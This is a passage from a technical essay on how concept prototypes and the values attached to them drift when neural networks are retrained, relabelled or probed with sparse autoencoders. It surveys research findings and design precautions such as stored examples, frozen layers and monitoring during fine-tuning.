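Much of the apparent similarity therefore came from the average that all the inputs shared, and their positions relative to it had changed more. The update may have changed which inputs are central, or it may have rotated the whole space. A rotation would lower the similarity but leave every distance the same. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the distances between inputs before and after the update.

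Xu and colleagues made this kind of comparison across prompts by measuring how similar every pair of concepts was and correlating the resulting patterns. The pattern from a prompt with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern from 120 examples. With 24 examples the correlation was 0.97, so the relations between concepts stayed almost unchanged once the prompt had enough context. But a correlation that high over thousands of pairs doesn't guarantee that the most central member of a particular category stays the same.

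### Drift at the edge of a category

Uneven drift seems strongest near the boundaries between concepts. In *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on new classes and then tested it on images from old ones. The further an image was from the text for its own class, the more its similarities to the classes changed. They found this across several datasets, models and training methods.

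Part of the reason is mathematical. Let P be the probability that the model assigns an image to the old class when the alternative is a new class. A small change Δm in the difference between the two classes' scores alters P by about

ΔP ≈ (1/τ)·P·(1 − P)·Δm,

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model distinguishes between scores. P·(1 − P) is 0.25 for an image halfway between the classes and about 0.05 for one that the model assigns to the old class with 95 per cent probability. The same change in score therefore has about five times as much effect on the borderline image. Borderline images also share more features with the new class, so training on that class tends to change their scores more.

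This partly helps the heir rule, because typical members should move less. But when a subclass moves, the mean of the whole concept moves too. If a subclass with 10 per cent of the members moves 10 units, the mean moves 1 unit, which could be enough to change a close result. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* also cites a finding by Masip and colleagues (2026) that forgetting in classifiers mainly rearranges classes with similar meanings. The subclasses of a single concept usually have similar meanings.

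He and colleagues designed a way to compensate for movement in these areas. For each old class, they take the five new images that most resemble it and alter them slightly to bring them closer to the class. They measure how training moves these altered images and shift the old prototype accordingly. This tracks an old class better than the average movement of all the new data does, but it requires some new images that resemble the class.

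### Different training runs

Training starts from random numbers generated from a seed, and a different seed can produce a different network from the same data. Two such networks don't share a coordinate system, so subtracting one's prototype from the other's would be meaningless. Researchers can still compare the patterns of similarity within each network.

Xu and colleagues compared 67 models in this way. Those that named the right word more than 70 per cent of the time had similar patterns, while those below 50 per cent differed from one another. This gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, although the models learned from overlapping kinds of text. It also suggests that capable models might often agree about which subclass is central. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't directly measure the effect of changing only the seed.

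The features of sparse autoencoders are much less consistent. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same internal vectors from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only about 30 per cent of them were shared across seeds. If an engineer attached a value to one of the other features, a second run might not produce a matching feature.

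### Learning finer labels

A system may also learn a finer label for something it already recognises. In 2021 Mohamed Abdelsalam and colleagues created a benchmark for this, called incremental implicitly-refined classification. A network might first learn to label images "bear". In a later round it is trained on images labelled only "polar bear", and must then give polar bears both labels. In their tests, methods that use the old network's outputs to train the new one did relatively well, but tended to give images too many labels.

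The benchmark treats the old label as something every subclass inherits, as in strict refactoring. But an ordinary classifier gives each image exactly one label, so training it on the new label lowers the score for the old one. Suppose it gives an image of a polar bear probability p of being labelled "bear", and the correct label is now "polar bear". The standard training rule lowers the score for "bear" in proportion to p, so the score falls most for the animals the network most confidently classified as bears.

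If a value depends on the "bear" label, polar bears lose it when people give them their own label, even though nobody has applied an heir rule. Brown bears keep the value if they are still labelled "bear". The heir is then whatever remains of the old category after relabelling. People often create finer labels for the kinds they care about most, so relabelling could remove the value from exactly those kinds.

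### Features that split or stay silent

Sparse autoencoders introduce splits themselves. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders of different sizes on one small language model. An autoencoder with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 features had three, including one for letters and one for digits. The researchers called this feature splitting. The language model was the same throughout, so the number of subclasses depended on how many features the researchers chose to give the autoencoder.

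In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, feature absorption. A feature that seems to represent a general concept fails to activate on some members of that concept because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word.

A small calculation shows why this happens. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t a direction for whatever else is special about "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The vector for "short" is s + t. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

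- with separate features for s and t, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2;
- with one feature that points along s + t, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

Training penalises the total strength of the feature activations, so it favours the single feature, and the general feature doesn't respond to "short". Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary's size or the penalty was not enough to solve the problem.

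Suppose a designer attaches a value to a "dog" feature, but a separate "Labrador" feature has absorbed its role for Labradors. The system would give Labradors no value, although they may be the most typical dogs. Common subclasses are probably especially at risk, because giving them their own feature reduces the penalty more often.

The missing information is still in the original network. Adding t to s doesn't change how far the vector extends along s, so a designer who measured the direction s directly would find that "short" begins with S. Attaching a value to a direction in the network would avoid absorption, but it would still favour extreme members, as with the vindaloos.

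### What a designer could fix in advance

The simplest precaution is to store examples. After each update, the designer can run them through the new network and recalculate the prototype without estimating the drift. In 2017 Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues used this approach in their iCaRL method, choosing examples whose average was close to that of the whole class.

A few important concepts take little storage. iCaRL kept 2,000 images for CIFAR-100, which take up about 6 megabytes uncompressed. Storing 100 prototypes of 64 numbers each takes about 26 kilobytes, but the network itself takes up around 44 megabytes. Privacy can be a bigger obstacle than storage, for instance when the examples are medical records.

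The sample also has to be large enough. When a concept splits in two, the prototype test picks the subclass with more members, so a small random sample of stored examples can favour the wrong subclass by chance. If 60 per cent of the original cases belonged to subclass A and the rest to subclass B, a sample of 20 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing more Bs than As, and about a 12 per cent chance of a tie. With 100 examples, the chance of more Bs than As is below 2 per cent.

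A recalculated prototype is based on the updated network's representations of the old examples, which may have become worse. Goswami and colleagues found that recalculating the vectors of all the stored documents raised the score only from 49.4 to 50.1, far less than subtracting the average drift from the queries did. The updated model had become worse at telling the old documents apart, and its document vectors had moved further than its query vectors.

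A designer who wants to preserve the original ranking could keep a copy of the old network and use it to score the subclasses, so that later training could not affect the result. This would require storing and running a second network, and the old network may not be able to distinguish the subclasses. If it never learned to detect metal, for example, it would give palladium and vanadium rubes the same vector and therefore the same score.

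Freezing only part of a network is a compromise. In *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train an image classifier on about half of the classes, freeze its lower layers, and then add a small module for each later group of classes. The modules' vectors had a similarity of 0.52 when each module learned from the one before it, and 0.85 when every module learned directly from the frozen layers. In the second case, the new classes have to rely largely on what the frozen layers learned at the start.

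Zhang and colleagues also set the prototypes' positions in advance. They space the classes so that every pair is separated by the same angle, and train the network to move each class's members towards its assigned position. This helps the network tell the classes apart, but it removes the information that a typicality test needs. If all the subclasses are equally far from one another, the one closest to the overall mean is the one with the most members. In the worked example, A would replace B as the heir, because B would no longer lie between the other two.

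Designers could also monitor a system for changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a procedure that pauses training after every 400 examples and measures the network's vectors and autoencoder features on a fixed set of test inputs. A designer could add examples of an important concept's subclasses to such a set and stop training if the subclasses' ranking changed. This would work only for subclasses the designer already knows about.

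Late splits are harder to prepare for. If a factory has handled only palladium rubes, all its stored examples contain palladium, and the prototype lies at their mean. When vanadium rubes appear, a typicality test is therefore certain to favor palladium. Storing more palladium rubes would not change this. The designer would have to record, along with the examples, whether the system should value only palladium rubes or whether those were just the ones available at the time.
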